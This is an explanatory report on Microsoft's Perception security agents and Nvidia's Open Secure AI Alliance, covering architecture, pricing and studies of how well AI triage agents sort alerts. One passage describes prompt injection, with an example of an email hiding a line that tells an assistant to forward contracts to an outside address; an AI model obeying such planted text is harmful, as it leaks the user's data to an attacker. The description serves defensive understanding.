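# Microsoft and Nvidia's push to use AI for active cyber defense in companies

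## What Microsoft and Nvidia announced

On 27 July 2026 Microsoft announced Project Perception, a commercial system of AI agents that look for weaknesses in a company's computer systems, investigate attacks and make fixes. An AI agent is a language model that works toward a goal in steps, using tools such as searches, code or security controls. On the same day the chipmaker Nvidia launched the Open Secure AI Alliance, a group of companies and open source organizations that share AI models and tools for defenders. The two announcements were separate, though Microsoft belongs to Nvidia's alliance.

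Trade publications soon treated the two announcements as one story, and MediaPost's *Microsoft Builds AI Cyberstack As Nvidia Launches Open-Source Alliance* (2026) paired them in its headline on 28 July. Perception's public preview, a trial stage before general release, began on 3 August, and TechRepublic's *Microsoft Project Perception Enters Public Preview* already raised questions about the agents' permissions and accuracy. On 4 August, members of the alliance proposed a scheme for sharing confidential reports of AI security incidents, which the Linux Foundation's *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* (2026) presents as a draft for public comment. The alliance was then a week old and had more than 120 members, according to SiliconANGLE's *Open Secure AI Alliance proposes SAFE guidelines as membership tops 120* (2026).

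On 7 August, John K. Waters covered both announcements in THE Journal's *Microsoft, Nvidia Push Enterprise AI into Active Cyber Defense* (2026). Waters noted that the companies had made the announcements separately and about different technologies, but argued that both mean businesses may have to redesign their security around AI agents that can reason and act at machine speed.

On 17 November, Microsoft renamed Perception to Microsoft Perception and declared it generally available (Microsoft, 2026, *What's new with Microsoft Perception at Ignite 2026*). Kovacs (2026), in *Microsoft Takes Perception Agentic Security Platform Out of Preview*, listed four "blue team" agents, which investigate and rank threats, and a Recon Agent as generally available. Integrations and a feature for shielding vulnerabilities, however, were still in preview.

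Microsoft sells the agents as a metered cloud service. SiliconANGLE's *Microsoft's introduces its first agent-powered cybersecurity model* (2026) reported that customers pay for what the agents consume, measured in Security Compute Units. They can pay as they go or commit for one or three years. Microsoft's product page describes Security Copilot, the company's chat assistant for security staff, as "AI that assists" and Perception as "AI that acts", with human approval for high-impact actions. The July launch also included a security model, MAI-Cyber-1-Flash, which Microsoft offers to vetted customers through its cloud. The model runs inside MDASH, Microsoft's harness for finding security flaws in source code. A harness is the software around one or more models that assigns tasks, supplies tools and data, and checks results.

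Nvidia announced an alliance rather than a product, and many of its members' contributions are free to download. Nvidia contributes a research harness, other tools, and open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run on their own computers. Nvidia's *Industry Leaders Unite in Open Secure AI Alliance* argues that defenders need software they can inspect and adapt. Nvidia also has a commercial interest, because it makes most of its money from the processors that AI models run on and gains if more companies run models themselves.

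### Guarding AI and defending with AI

Waters described a shift from protecting AI models toward using AI to defend companies. People call both "AI security", which makes them easy to confuse.

The older job is to secure the AI. Waters named three dangers: prompt injection, unauthorized access and data exposure. The last two also affect other software. In prompt injection, which is particular to language models, an attacker plants text in material an AI system reads so that the system will follow the attacker's instructions. For example, an attacker might email an employee whose AI assistant summarizes incoming messages, and hide a line telling the assistant to forward the latest contracts to an outside address. The assistant receives both the employee's request and the attacker's line as text, so it may follow the attacker's line. On some Windows computers, Microsoft's Defender software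 can examine an agent's prompts, the tools it calls and their responses. It can then block a risky action before it runs and raise an alert, according to Redmond Channel Partner's *Microsoft Targets AI-Era Threats with Project Perception and Stronger Agent Security*.

The newer job is to use AI to protect systems that may have nothing to do with AI. One of Perception's agents does the same work as a human investigator, following evidence of an attack across laptops, accounts, email and cloud services. It reconstructs the order of events, works out what the intruder reached and recommends a response, such as isolating a device.

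"Shift" is probably too strong a word for what happened in July. Microsoft announced new Defender protections for AI agents alongside Perception, so it was expanding both its work on securing AI and its use of AI for defense. The word fits the alliance even less well. Nvidia's *AI Leaders Propose SAFE Guidelines for Cybersecurity Transparency* lists many tools from members that restrict, identify or monitor AI agents, which is the older work of securing AI. Other contributions on the list use AI for defense, such as CrowdStrike's work on a small model that triages security detections.

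The two jobs also depend on each other. An agent that investigates attacks has to read emails, files and logs that attackers may have written, so it is a target for prompt injection. If it can disable accounts or change security settings, it is a more attractive target than an email assistant.

### How a company defends itself without agents

When an attacker steals an employee's password through a fake login page and uses it to sign in from another country, the sign-in leaves a record. Security products collect such records, or signals, from devices, accounts, networks and cloud services. Hayete Gallot, who runs Microsoft's security business, said the company sees about 100 trillion signals a day, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft Launches Flurry of AI Security Initiatives to Combat AI-Enabled Threats* (2026). A single large company collects fewer, but still far too many for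 anyone to read, so software compares them with rules and known patterns and raises an alert when something looks wrong.

Alerts go to the security operations center (SOC), the team that monitors an organization's systems and responds to attacks. An analyst starts by triaging them, which means deciding which alerts are real and which to handle first. A sign-in from abroad, for example, could come from a thief or from a salesperson who has just landed. If the analyst suspects a thief, they investigate which mailboxes the intruder opened and whether the intruder downloaded anything or moved on to another machine. This often requires combining information from several products.

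The next step is containment, which means stopping the attack from spreading, for example by isolating a device or disabling an account. If the analyst is wrong, the salesperson at the airport is locked out of their email.

If the intruder got in through a software flaw, the SOC often opens a ticket for the team that runs the affected machines to install a patch. The flaw may well have been public for months. A known flaw can have a publicly numbered record, called a CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures), so that vendors and defenders can be sure they are discussing the same one. Someone still has to find which machines have the flaw, check that the patch does not break them and schedule the installation.

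Machines collect the signals and raise the alerts, and people do most of what follows. The United Nations University (UNU, 2026) called this the "detect-investigate-ticket-remediate" workflow, which Perception is supposed to replace with a continuous cycle. Work can wait at every handoff. In its November post, Microsoft complained that defense too often proceeds "one alert, one investigation, and one response at a time", and said that queue length and analyst capacity limit it. Microsoft also claims that Perception compresses about 146 hours of specialist time in a single workflow, a figure that Futurum Group's *Microsoft’s Project Perception Bets on Agents That Act, Not Just Alert* connected with overworked security teams.

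These descriptions of the problem come from a company selling a product to solve it, and the 146-hour figure is a marketing claim. The complaint is much older than the product, though. *Active Cyber Defense*, a paper about an earlier US military effort to speed up detection and response, cited a Verizon report on data breaches to show that intruders got in within hours while network owners took months to notice.

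### What "active cyber defense" means

That military effort is one source of the phrase in Waters's headline. The US *Department of Defense Strategy for Operating in Cyberspace*, published in July 2011, set out five initiatives, the second of which was to protect the department's own networks with new ways of operating. It defined active cyber defense as the department's "synchronized, real-time capability to discover, detect, analyze, and mitigate threats and vulnerabilities".

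The US Department of Defense's *DOD Releases First Strategy for Operating in Cyberspace* places active defenses "on department networks", where sensors and software were to stop malicious code before it did damage. The Arms Control Association's *Pentagon Issues Cyber Strategy* likewise describes the aim as preventing intrusions into the department's networks. These defenses were active because they dealt with threats in real time, rather than recording the damage for later study. This definition is more modest than "active" may suggest, since the word can sound like a threat to strike at someone, particularly when a defense ministry uses it.

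The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) uses nearly the same name for a broader programme, Active Cyber Defence, which the British government announced on 1 November 2016. Levy (2016), in *Active Cyber Defence*, described a plan to tackle a significant proportion of the attacks on the UK "in a relatively automated way", with the government testing each measure on itself. The plan was aimed at common attacks. Levy expected it to do nothing about highly targeted attacks, at least at first, but hoped that reducing the common ones would give skilled defenders more time for the targeted ones. According to the NCSC's *Active Cyber Defence The 6th Year*, the programme launched in 2017 and aims to protect most people in the UK from most of the harm that most attacks cause, most of the time.

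The British programme reaches well beyond any one organization's network. The NCSC's *Active Cyber Defence services* include a takedown service that finds malicious websites and notifies the host or owner to get them removed. Other services stop public-sector users from reaching harmful internet addresses, analyse suspicious emails forwarded by the public, and check organizations' websites for common weaknesses. A takedown affects the attacker's equipment, but the NCSC asks the hosting company to act rather than breaking in.

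"Hacking back" means that the victim of an attack breaks into the attacker's computers, perhaps to delete stolen files or disable the machines. Besides the legal problems, the victim may end up attacking another victim, because attackers often work through computers they have hijacked. Levy's plan left room for the state to go further. He wrote that the government would still "demotivate our adversaries in ways that only GCHQ can do", referring to Britain's signals intelligence agency, and called the wording "euphemistic by design". Whatever that covers, he did not extend it to companies.

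As applied to Microsoft's product, active cyber defense means finding weaknesses and attacks and acting against them inside the defender's own systems. This is close to the American sense of the term, with a company in place of the military. The US standards agency NIST sets the same boundary in its glossary entry for *cyberspace defense*, which covers actions "within protected cyberspace" against threats that have breached security or are about to.

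Perception acts only on the customer's own systems, not the attacker's. Its agents can disable an account or isolate a laptop. Even its "red team" agents, which look for ways in as an attacker would, search only the customer's systems. The alliance fits the term "active cyber defense" more loosely, because it supplies models and tools and leaves each company to run its own defense.

### Rival launches in 2026

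Other companies entered this market before Microsoft. Anthropic previewed its Mythos model in April 2026 alongside Project Glasswing, an initiative to use the model to strengthen software security. On 21 July, six days before Microsoft's event, Google launched Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber and Cisco released Antares, a family of small open-weight models that help locate known vulnerabilities in code.

Most of these launches are tools for finding flaws, as is Microsoft's own MDASH. Futurum Group put Mythos and MDASH in that category and remarked that "finding is not defending". It saw Perception's real advance as the attempt to carry a problem through to a fix. By that standard, the closest rival is another Google product, AI Threat Defense, which came out in May. It also has red, blue and green agents, built by the security company Wiz, and Infosecurity Magazine pointed out the resemblance.

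Two of the rivals, Cisco and Wiz, belong to Nvidia's alliance alongside Microsoft, and Cisco has contributed two of its Antares models. Anthropic is not on Nvidia's list of members.

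## How Microsoft Perception turns security data into action

Perception uses records of activity on a company's computers to make changes to those computers, such as isolating a laptop or installing a patch. Microsoft's *Rethinking security for the age of AI*, the announcement of 27 July, divides this process into six layers: signals, context, models, a harness, agents and actuators. Microsoft wrote at length about context but said very little about actuators, the controls that carry out an agent's decision, even though that is the layer where a mistake does damage.

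### Signals

Companies that use Microsoft's security products already have the bottom layer. Sensors in those products record sign-ins, incoming emails, program launches and settings changes. Entra manages accounts and reports who signs in, Defender monitors laptops and servers, and Sentinel gathers logs from many sources. The layer passes on streams of events about devices, identities, alerts and exposures. An exposure is a weakness an attacker might use, such as an unpatched server reachable from the internet.

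The usual failure here is missing data. A server without a sensor sends no records, so it can look idle to an agent. WWT's *Microsoft's Project Perception makes a statement on Agentic AI defense*, a commentary from a technology reseller, warns that companies that treated logging as a compliance chore will leave their AI defense with too little visibility into their systems.

Products from other vendors can leave similar gaps. In August, TechRepublic advised companies that use several vendors to check which records and actions Perception supported outside Microsoft's products. By November, three of the agents could read signals from some other vendors, and Microsoft said support for more would follow in the coming months.

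### Context

An agent could in principle work from the raw events, but it would spend much of its effort identifying the people and systems involved. Suppose it needs to know whether an attacker who takes over one employee's account could reach the payroll database. No single log contains the answer. The agent has to look up the groups the account belongs to, then the machines on which those groups have administrator rights, then any other accounts whose passwords those machines store, and finally what those accounts can do on the database. The records are in different products and often identify the same person differently, by email address in one and by a string of digits in another. After each search, the agent has to match names and work out what to look for next, and it has to start over when another question comes up.

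The context layer does the matching beforehand. It takes the event streams, adds threat intelligence (what Microsoft knows about attackers and their methods) and maintains a graph, a set of points connected by lines. The points represent things such as accounts, groups, devices and databases. The lines record relations, for instance that an account belongs to a group or a group has administrator rights on a server. Microsoft describes a "continuously updated representation" of a customer's assets, identities, relationships, risks and activities. To answer the payroll question, conventional software can quickly search the graph for an unbroken chain of lines from the account to the database, and the agent has to read only that chain.

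Microsoft's diagram of this layer includes a graph of identities, a graph of exposures, and an attack graph that maps the routes an intruder could take. Process trees record which program started another on a machine, so an agent can, for example, trace a command window back to the email attachment that opened it.

The graph lowers costs by reducing how much text the agent's language model has to read. Providers generally charge for every token the model reads or writes, a token being a piece of text about the length of a short word. In a hypothetical case, an agent without a graph runs 12 searches to answer the payroll question, and each returns 200 records of 100 tokens, so the model reads 12 × 200 × 100 = 240,000 tokens. With a graph, it receives a chain of four relations and a few details on each, perhaps 500 tokens in all. Better searches would narrow the gap, but an agent that works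 in steps often sends the model its earlier results again at each step, which would widen it. Red, blue and green agents investigating the same matter can also share one graph instead of each repeating the searches.

Shorter input may also make the agents more accurate, because they have fewer chances to confuse two accounts or overlook the record that matters. Microsoft claims gains in accuracy and consistency, but its July announcement contains no measurements of them, or of the saving. Gallot, Microsoft's security chief, told GeekWire that reasoning about 100 trillion signals, the company's daily total, is "not really effective". The argument also holds for the records of a single large company, although no agent would have to read 100 trillion signals.

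The agents depend on an accurate graph. They overlook a route that an attacker can take if a line is missing, and they chase a route that no longer exists if the graph still shows a permission that an administrator has already removed. In July Microsoft promised that agents would have a near real-time understanding of the customer's systems. But in November Microsoft (2026) told users of Intune, its product for managing devices, that improvements were moving device data "closer to near real time", which suggests that some of it still lagged. Intune users can at least see timestamps on the data, and Perception flags partial answers.

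Futurum Group raised the same doubt, asking whether the underlying data matches reality. Forrester's *Microsoft’s Project Perception Announcement And How To Implement It Right*, an analyst comment from launch day, adds that an agent with badly structured data will spend time and money looking for the right data, or may make it up.

Sharing one graph also makes errors harder to catch. When a blue agent reviews a red agent's finding, it is likely to confirm any error that came from the graph they both rely on, even though the review looks like a second opinion. An agent can check the raw logs, but then it has to do the reading that the graph was supposed to save.

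Forrester observed that the more activity a vendor's platform can monitor, the better its agents will perform, so a customer who buys the agents has a reason to buy the rest of the platform. This benefits Microsoft, which already sells products for accounts, devices, email and cloud services, but is less good for customers who may later want to switch vendors.

### Models and harness

The models receive a task with the relevant context and return text, such as a verdict on an alert, a database query, a plan or code. Perception uses several models and chooses among them by quality, reliability, speed and cost. Forrester compared this arrangement to a multiplexer, a device that switches between inputs, and recommends it to anyone who builds a harness. In July, Microsoft was using its own model, MAI-Cyber-1-Flash, only on software flaws, inside MDASH, and planned to use it for other security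 work later. The benchmark score published with the launch therefore does not measure how well Perception investigates a break-in.

A model's output can be fluent and confident but wrong. It can also vary from day to day for the same question, which makes mistakes hard to reproduce. Choosing a cheap model for a case that turns out to be difficult can also cause errors.

According to Futurum Group, an orchestrator agent in the harness routes work to the other agents, and a shared channel called a message bus passes context between them. Agent 365, Microsoft's console for keeping track of a company's AI agents, handles their identities and governance. A playbook is a reusable plan that brings together the agents needed for a particular result, such as reducing the risk from known exposures. A person can start work by describing a goal in chat or picking a playbook, or an event can trigger a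 playbook automatically before any analyst has opened the alert.

Each run produces a session. United Nations University's *Project Perception Is in Public Preview. Now Comes the Evidence Test* (2026) describes sessions as the record of what the agents did and recommended and where people approved or intervened. A user can read an agent's reasoning, reject a recommendation, suggest an alternative or stop the session. Without the session record, nobody could work out afterwards which agent went wrong.

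Forrester warned that systems of several agents can suffer cascading failures. If the first agent misreads a log, the next may treat its conclusion as fact. If each of five steps independently succeeds 95% of the time and nothing catches the errors, the whole job succeeds only about 77% of the time (0.95⁵). This is not an estimate of Perception's reliability, since real steps are not independent and later agents will catch some mistakes, but it illustrates why good results for one agent do not show how well the whole chain works. Forrester had heard good things from users of Microsoft's earlier Phishing Triage Agent, but noted that Perception is much more complex.

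### Agents and actuators

Microsoft took the colors for Perception's agents from security teams, which already used them to distinguish people who play the attacker from those who defend (Foley, 2026, *Microsoft's Latest Security Play*). Red agents look for routes into the company, blue agents investigate and judge which risks matter, and green agents fix problems. Microsoft calls this a closed loop. Because a fix changes the company's systems, the red agents search again to check whether the route is gone and whether the fix has opened another. A yearly test by human attackers cannot check each fix this way, because the systems change many times between tests.

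In the demonstrations that Forrester described, blue agents worked both before and after the red agents. They first read threat intelligence and passed it to the red agents, which evaluated attack paths and scanned for flaws. The blue agents then ranked the results and wrote new detections, the rules that raise alerts. Green agents drafted repairs to the code and opened a pull request, a proposed change that developers can review before they accept it. All of these demonstrations were about making web applications safer.

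The loop describes prevention. When an attack is already under way, the work starts with blue agents, which sort the alerts, trace the intrusion and recommend how to contain it. A red agent does not need to find the route, because the intruder has already found it.

The last layer uses actuators to turn decisions into changes. Microsoft's *Project Perception*, the product page from the preview, defines an actuator as a mechanism that produces "a real-world effect, not just a recommendation". Gallot told GeekWire that Microsoft's existing security products would both spot problems and act on them, so most actuators are probably familiar controls, such as the command that isolates a laptop, triggered by an agent. Microsoft officials gave no specifics in July about how the mechanism works, according to Foley.

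Actuators can fail even when the agent's decision is right. A laptop may be offline when the command arrives, or a patch may install and then stop an important program from starting. Some actions are much easier to undo than others. An administrator can re-enable an account in a minute, but a server that will not restart after a patch may take all night to repair. The United Nations University asked in August what rollback options Perception offers and what happens when a recommendation is wrong. Microsoft's main protections are limited permissions for each agent, human approval before critical actions and a log of every action.

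### An invented example: the contractor's account

In this invented example, a contractor finishes a job at a retail company, and nobody disables the account. The account belongs to the Reporting group, whose members have administrator rights on a report server. That server stores a password for the customer database.

A red agent searches the graph for routes to the database and finds this one. It also finds that the account does not require a code from a phone at sign-in, so a stolen password would be enough to get in. The problem has never triggered an alert because nobody has done anything suspicious.

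A blue agent then judges how much the route matters. The database holds the addresses and orders of 400,000 customers, so a theft would be serious. The available logs show no sign-in from the account since March, so the agent concludes that nobody is using the route yet. It gives the problem a high priority without declaring an attack, and drafts a rule that raises an alert if anyone signs in with the account.

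A green agent compares possible fixes. Disabling the account would close this route. Removing the Reporting group's administrator rights would also close the routes that begin with its 30 other members, who only need to read reports. The agent proposes both changes, an administrator approves them, and the actuators carry them out. The red agent searches again and no longer finds a route.

Suppose a warehouse program signs in with the contractor's account every night through an old login server that has no sensor. The account looks abandoned in the graph, although the company depends on it. The red agent reports it, the blue agent finds no recent use, the green agent proposes disabling it, and the administrator sees the same evidence and agrees. The next morning, the warehouse cannot print shipping labels. Every agent did its job properly, but the approval step did not catch the mistake because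 the administrator had the same incomplete records, though someone at the warehouse might have known the account was in use.

### What Microsoft promised and what it shipped

In July Microsoft described the whole loop in the present tense, including green agents that "take corrective actions". Customers received it in pieces.

Reports differ on who could try Perception in August. Microsoft announced a public preview for 3 August, but CRN's *Microsoft’s Project Perception Gives Partners New Security AI Tools* called it a private preview, and Forrester expected it to be open to a select group of customers. Foley reported that it would open worldwide to business customers who were already testing MDASH. The preview was probably public in the sense that Microsoft advertised it publicly but gave access to a narrower group. The agents worked in Defender at first, and Microsoft planned to bring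 them to its other security products.

In October Microsoft extended Perception to the AI agents that companies run. Perception and Agent 365 now share one registry of agents, so security and IT staff see the same list. Each agent has a risk score that reflects how securely the company has configured it, what it can reach and whether its actions are drifting from its task.

The general release followed on 17 November at Ignite, Microsoft's annual conference. The table lists the agents that Microsoft and Kovacs named.

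| Agent | What it does | Status on 17 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Recon Agent (red) | Looks for ways into the company's systems | Generally available |
| Triage Agent (blue) | Gives a verdict on an alert and explains it | Generally available |
| Attack Investigation Agent (blue) | Reconstructs an attack and recommends a response | Generally available |
| Detection Authoring Agent (blue) | Writes rules that detect attacks | Generally available |
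| Posture Prioritization Agent (green) | Ranks exposures by risk | Generally available |
| Risk Reduction Agent (green) | Coordinates patches and temporary protection | Public preview |
| Vulnerability Remediation Agent (in Intune) | Turns ranked risks into plans for approval | Introduced at Ignite |

Kovacs counted four blue agents as generally available, one more than the table lists. The fourth may be the Posture Prioritization Agent. In July Microsoft assigned the blue agents to decide which risks matter, but by November it had moved the ranking of exposures to the green agents.

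According to Microsoft, the Triage Agent can handle about 80% of the alerts in a typical Defender queue, though that figure doesn't measure how often its verdicts are right. Confirmed threats go to the Attack Investigation Agent, which also examines activity that never raised an alert. This helps because a careful intruder may trigger only one alert in a long series of steps. The Detection Authoring Agent can write rules for the data formats of other vendors' products as well as Microsoft's, but the integrations with those other products were still in preview.

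Customers could rely on ranking, one of the green functions, as a finished feature. The Posture Prioritization Agent scores each exposure by how likely an attack is, how much harm it could do, how important the affected systems are, how easily an attacker could reach and exploit the weakness, and how many resources it affects. The agent also looks for single fixes that reduce the risk to several systems. This is sensible when time is limited, since removing rights from one group, as in the invented example, can do more to reduce risk than dozens of separate repairs.

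The Risk Reduction Agent is supposed to act on the ranking. When a patch exists, the agent coordinates its installation through Intune, while the IT department keeps control of deployment. When a company cannot patch immediately, the agent can shield the flaw temporarily and track it until someone fixes it permanently. Shielding could be valuable for a hospital or factory that can restart its machines only at certain times. Both the agent and its shielding function were in preview, so customers could try them in November, but it would have been unwise to depend on them.

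The Vulnerability Remediation Agent is for the IT staff who install the fixes. They often receive a list from the security team without the reasons behind it, and Microsoft wants them to review plans instead of chasing tickets. The agent prepares a plan for someone else to approve, but doesn't make the repairs by itself. After the release, Microsoft wrote on the product page that green agents prioritize risks and "recommend actions", a weaker claim than its promise in July.

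The first half of the loop was much further along than the second. In November, a company could use finished features to have agents search for attack routes, sort alerts, investigate attacks and rank weaknesses. Carrying a weakness through to a fix, which Forrester saw as part of what set Perception apart, depended largely on preview features and on people. Microsoft may have been right to release it in this order, since a bad fix can take down a server, which is worse than the time wasted on a bad ranking.

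### Paying by the unit

During the preview, Microsoft said that agents consume Security Compute Units at different rates depending on how intensive the task is. An investigation that follows an intruder through email, laptops and cloud services should therefore cost more than a verdict on a single alert. The bill is the price per unit multiplied by the total units used, which is the sum of each task type's number of runs times its units per run.

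Billing by usage makes the cost of a system that is meant to run all the time depend on what attackers do. Suppose a company has 1,000 alerts and 20 investigations on a normal day. At invented rates of 0.1 units per alert and 3 per investigation, it uses 100 + 60 = 160 units a day. If a phishing campaign triples the alerts and raises the number of investigations to 100, the company uses 300 + 300 = 600 units a day, almost four times as many. With human analysts, the same campaign would have produced a longer queue and perhaps some overtime. Most companies would rather pay than wait during an attack, but they should expect the extra expense in the same week as the attack. An attacker could also set off harmless alerts to run up the bill.

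Customers have some control over spending because they decide which events start a playbook. A company might triage every alert immediately but search for new attack routes only once a week. Microsoft provides a cost estimator and a dashboard that shows spending by agent, playbook and user, and customers can set a budget and track spending against it. It is better to decide beforehand whether to pay more or go back to working by hand if the budget runs out during an attack.

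Customers make the one- or three-year commitment through the AI Flex Plan, which covers several of Microsoft's AI services. They can move spending between these services, for example from Perception to GitHub Copilot, the company's coding assistant. Use of Perception also counts toward any larger spending commitment they have made for Azure, Microsoft's cloud. These terms make an unexpected bill easier to absorb but do not make costs more predictable. Predictability was one of the things the United Nations University told buyers to test during the preview.

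It is also hard to tell how much of the saving from the context layer reaches customers. The graph lowers Microsoft's costs by reducing the number of tokens the models read, but customers pay by the unit, and Microsoft decides how many units a task consumes. A company can better judge whether the agents are cheap by dividing its monthly bill by the number of investigations and fixes its staff accepted, then comparing the result with what the same work cost before.

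## How well AI agents sort and investigate alerts

Agents that sort and investigate alerts, such as Perception's blue agents, may mistakenly close an alert about a real attack, and perhaps nobody will look at it again. They may also pass on so many false alarms that analysts are as busy as before.

### From alert to verdict

An alert is a short record of the rule that fired, the time, and the device or account involved. *GenAI-Driven Threat Detection with Microsoft Security Copilot* (Freitas and Gharib, 2026) describes how one of Microsoft's agents then gathers related records. The agent chooses the log tables that seem relevant, retrieves events involving the same people, devices or internet addresses, and searches once more using any new ones it finds. Across about 10,300 incidents, it retrieved a median of 3,456 rows per incident, and summarizing the repetitive rows reduced the median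 to 887.

An agent's log queries have to search for the right information, and a valid query can still search the wrong week or account. CrowdStrike trained an older Nvidia Nemotron model to write log queries, and 96% of them were valid, but they scored only 2.50 out of 5 for meaning.

Next, the agent forms possible explanations, such as a thief using the account or an administrator doing routine maintenance. For each one, it works out what evidence would count for or against it, then looks for that evidence. Microsoft's agent leaves existing alerts out of this search, since it might otherwise decide that an account is compromised merely because alerts mention it.

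Finally, the agent gives a verdict with its reasons. *Cybersecurity Detection Classification with Reasoning-enabled Language Models* (Khanna, Nandan and colleagues, 2026) describes a case in which a sensor reported process injection, a way of hiding malicious code inside a legitimate program. The model classified the alert as benign. Its reasons, which an analyst can check, were that a standard Windows service had started PowerPoint in the normal way and that this was common both at the company and elsewhere.

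### Why rare attacks make triage hard

Suppose 10,000 alerts arrive and 50 are real. An agent that catches 95% of the real ones and wrongly flags 2% of the others would flag about 48 real alerts and 199 false ones, so only about 19% of the alerts it flags would be real. If it wrongly flagged 0.1% of the others instead, there would be about 10 false alarms, and about 83% of the flagged alerts would be real.

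The share of flagged alerts that are real is called precision, and the share of real ones that the agent catches is called recall. If p is the share of all alerts that are real, r is recall and f is the false-alarm rate, then:

precision = (p × r) / (p × r + (1 − p) × f)

When few alerts are real, the false-positive rate affects precision far more than recall does. Perfect recall would raise precision only from 19% to 20%. The rate of one real alert in 200 is invented, but Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues (2026) write in *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* that analysts process tens of thousands of alerts a day and confirm a compromise in only a negligible fraction.

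Accuracy, the share of all verdicts that are right, is a poor measure when few alerts are real threats. If 50 of 10,000 alerts were real, an agent that dismissed every alert would be 99.5% accurate and miss all 50 threats. CrowdStrike advertises over 98% accuracy for its Charlotte AI triage agent, measured against its own analysts' decisions. Buyers can't judge that figure without knowing what share of those alerts were real threats.

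Small tests also can't settle the question. *Before You Hand Over the Wheel (2026)* tested models on 135 alerts, 80 of which were false alarms, and found that GPT-5, now an old model, recognized the false ones almost perfectly. But even a perfect score on those 80 would be compatible with a false-alarm rate of nearly 4%. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is below 0.1%, an agent would have to recognize about 3,000 false alarms without a mistake. *A Survey of Agentic AI and Cybersecurity (2026)* reports perfect precision and recall for a triage agent on just six synthetic alerts.

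### What Microsoft's 80% counts

Microsoft estimated its November figure of about 80% for Perception's Triage Agent from about 8 million alerts and does not guarantee each customer the same share, according to Antipov's *Один ИИ взламывает, второй расследует, третий чинит* (2026) and Spcnet.it's *Microsoft Perception è ora generalmente disponibile* (2026).

The figure measures only coverage. Antipov, Spcnet.it and Microsoft's product page give no accuracy figure for the agent. The 20% of alerts that the agent can't handle may also take up much more than 20% of the analysts' time if they are the difficult ones.

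Coverage has grown. Earlier in the year, Microsoft's documentation described a triage agent that had started with phishing and was adding some identity and cloud alerts. Microsoft (2026) said that its phishing triage identified 6.5 times more malicious alerts than human analysts working alone. That would be a large gain in recall, but an agent can find more malicious emails partly by flagging more emails overall, so the number of harmless emails it flagged also matters.

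### Microsoft's agent on live incidents

The 80% is separate from the 80.1% precision that Freitas and Gharib reported in May for another Microsoft agent, Security Copilot's Dynamic Threat Detection Agent. That agent investigates incidents that Microsoft's software has already marked as important, rather than triaging alerts, and writes a new alert if it finds malicious activity that the existing ones missed. It did so in about 15% of the incidents it investigated.

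Over 120 days, customers at 208 organizations graded 1,088 of these alerts and judged 871 correct. Precision was lowest, at 72.9%, for the opening stage of an attack, when there is little evidence and an attacker's sign-in can look like an employee's unusual but harmless one. Security Point Break's *Microsoft Reveals Production Metrics for Defender’s AI Hunter* (2026) noted that almost none of Microsoft's competitors had published comparable data.

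The study deserves credit for that, but its 80.1% figure is hard to apply elsewhere. Customers graded only a small share of alerts, and may have been more likely to grade the ones that surprised them. The agent also worked on incidents that already looked serious, where attacks are presumably much more common than in an ordinary queue. The live figures come from GPT-4.1, which was already old when the study came out.

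Customer grades also can't reveal attacks that the agent missed. To estimate how much it misses, Freitas and Gharib took 10 complex incidents, removed every alert about one stage of the attack, and checked whether the agent could rediscover that stage from the remaining logs. With GPT-5.4, which is newer but no longer current, 97% of the agent's alerts were right and it recovered 66% of the hidden activity. In a simpler version, where the model judged each log row separately, only 64% of alerts were right and 44% of the activity was recovered. Forming and testing explanations therefore seems to help a lot, although ten incidents are too few to tell how much.

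The agent is cheap enough that it could investigate many incidents nobody would otherwise have time for. The median investigation cost $2.04 in model tokens. Jobs with a single incident took a median of 28 minutes, most of it spent fetching and preparing logs. Khanna and colleagues estimate that an analyst spends about an hour on each detection, though that is a different task. Freitas and Gharib cite internal Microsoft measurements suggesting that organizations never resolve 51% of their incidents.

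### Tests with known answers

Researchers can count missed attacks directly if they know in advance which alerts are attack-related. Tsegai and colleagues replayed four days of recorded logs that contained a multi-stage attack, then tested AI agents on 1,247 of the resulting alerts, 225 of which were attack-related. Each agent received one alert at a time and had to search the logs for any other information. Five common agent designs missed between 40.4% and 70.2% of the attack alerts.

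The agents often took an empty search as a sign that nothing was wrong. When searches for surrounding activity returned no records, four of the five agent designs dismissed at least 88% of the attack alerts. The agents also ran about as many searches before closing an alert as before escalating it, although closing it is riskier because it ends the investigation.

Asking an agent to review its own work made its decisions less accurate. In one design, the review corrected 16 wrong decisions but made 79 right ones wrong. In another, it corrected 25 and made 132 wrong. The reviewer mostly reinterpreted the evidence it already had instead of looking for more.

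Tsegai and colleagues used these findings to design a system called AIDA. One agent commits to a proposed verdict, another challenges it without seeing the first agent's reasoning context, and a judge either decides or asks for more evidence. The judge requires stronger evidence to close an alert than to escalate it. AIDA missed 3.1% of the attack alerts and, by the published figures, raised about 12 false alarms, a false-alarm rate of about 1.2%. About 95% of the alerts it flagged were real. If only one alert in 200 were real, about 29% of flagged alerts would be real at the same error rates.

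This test was also easier than AIDA's score suggests. Two web-server rules produced 220 of the 225 attack alerts and none of the harmless ones. A filter that flagged every alert from those two rules would have beaten AIDA, catching 98% of the attack alerts with no false alarms. The agents weren't given this information, so the failures of the five common designs are still informative. But the result is weak evidence of how well AIDA would detect the use of stolen passwords or an intruder moving quietly between machines, especially because the researchers designed AIDA after studying mistakes on the same alerts.

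*ExCyTIn-Bench* (Wu, Velazco and colleagues, 2025), a Microsoft project, tests investigation instead of triage. It has 7,542 questions about 57 tables of logs from a controlled Microsoft cloud environment. To write the questions, the researchers turned the logs into graphs of the evidence and picked pairs of points. They gave the agent one point as background and asked for the other. For instance, an agent might be told that an employee opened a malicious attachment and have to find the internet address that the malware contacted. This is a good test of whether an agent can follow a chain of evidence through many tables. However, the agent knows that there is something to find, whereas investigating most real alerts turns up nothing.

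Tsegai and colleagues describe CyberSOCEval as a test of malware analysis and reasoning about threat intelligence, so a high score is not evidence that a model can triage a queue of alerts.

### When an agent's confidence is usable

An agent can act on its high-confidence verdicts and leave the other alerts to people, provided that its confidence is calibrated. This means that about 90% of the verdicts it gives with 90% confidence are right.

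Khanna and colleagues at CrowdStrike built such a system from Nemotron 3 Nano, a small open-weight model from Nvidia. They had about 490,000 alerts from Windows computers, which human analysts had labeled malicious or benign. They trained the model on eight weeks of alerts, used the next two weeks for validation, and tested it on the week after. Accuracy on the validation data rose from 62.0% with a handwritten prompt to 87.7% after training. In the test week, it was 82.6%.

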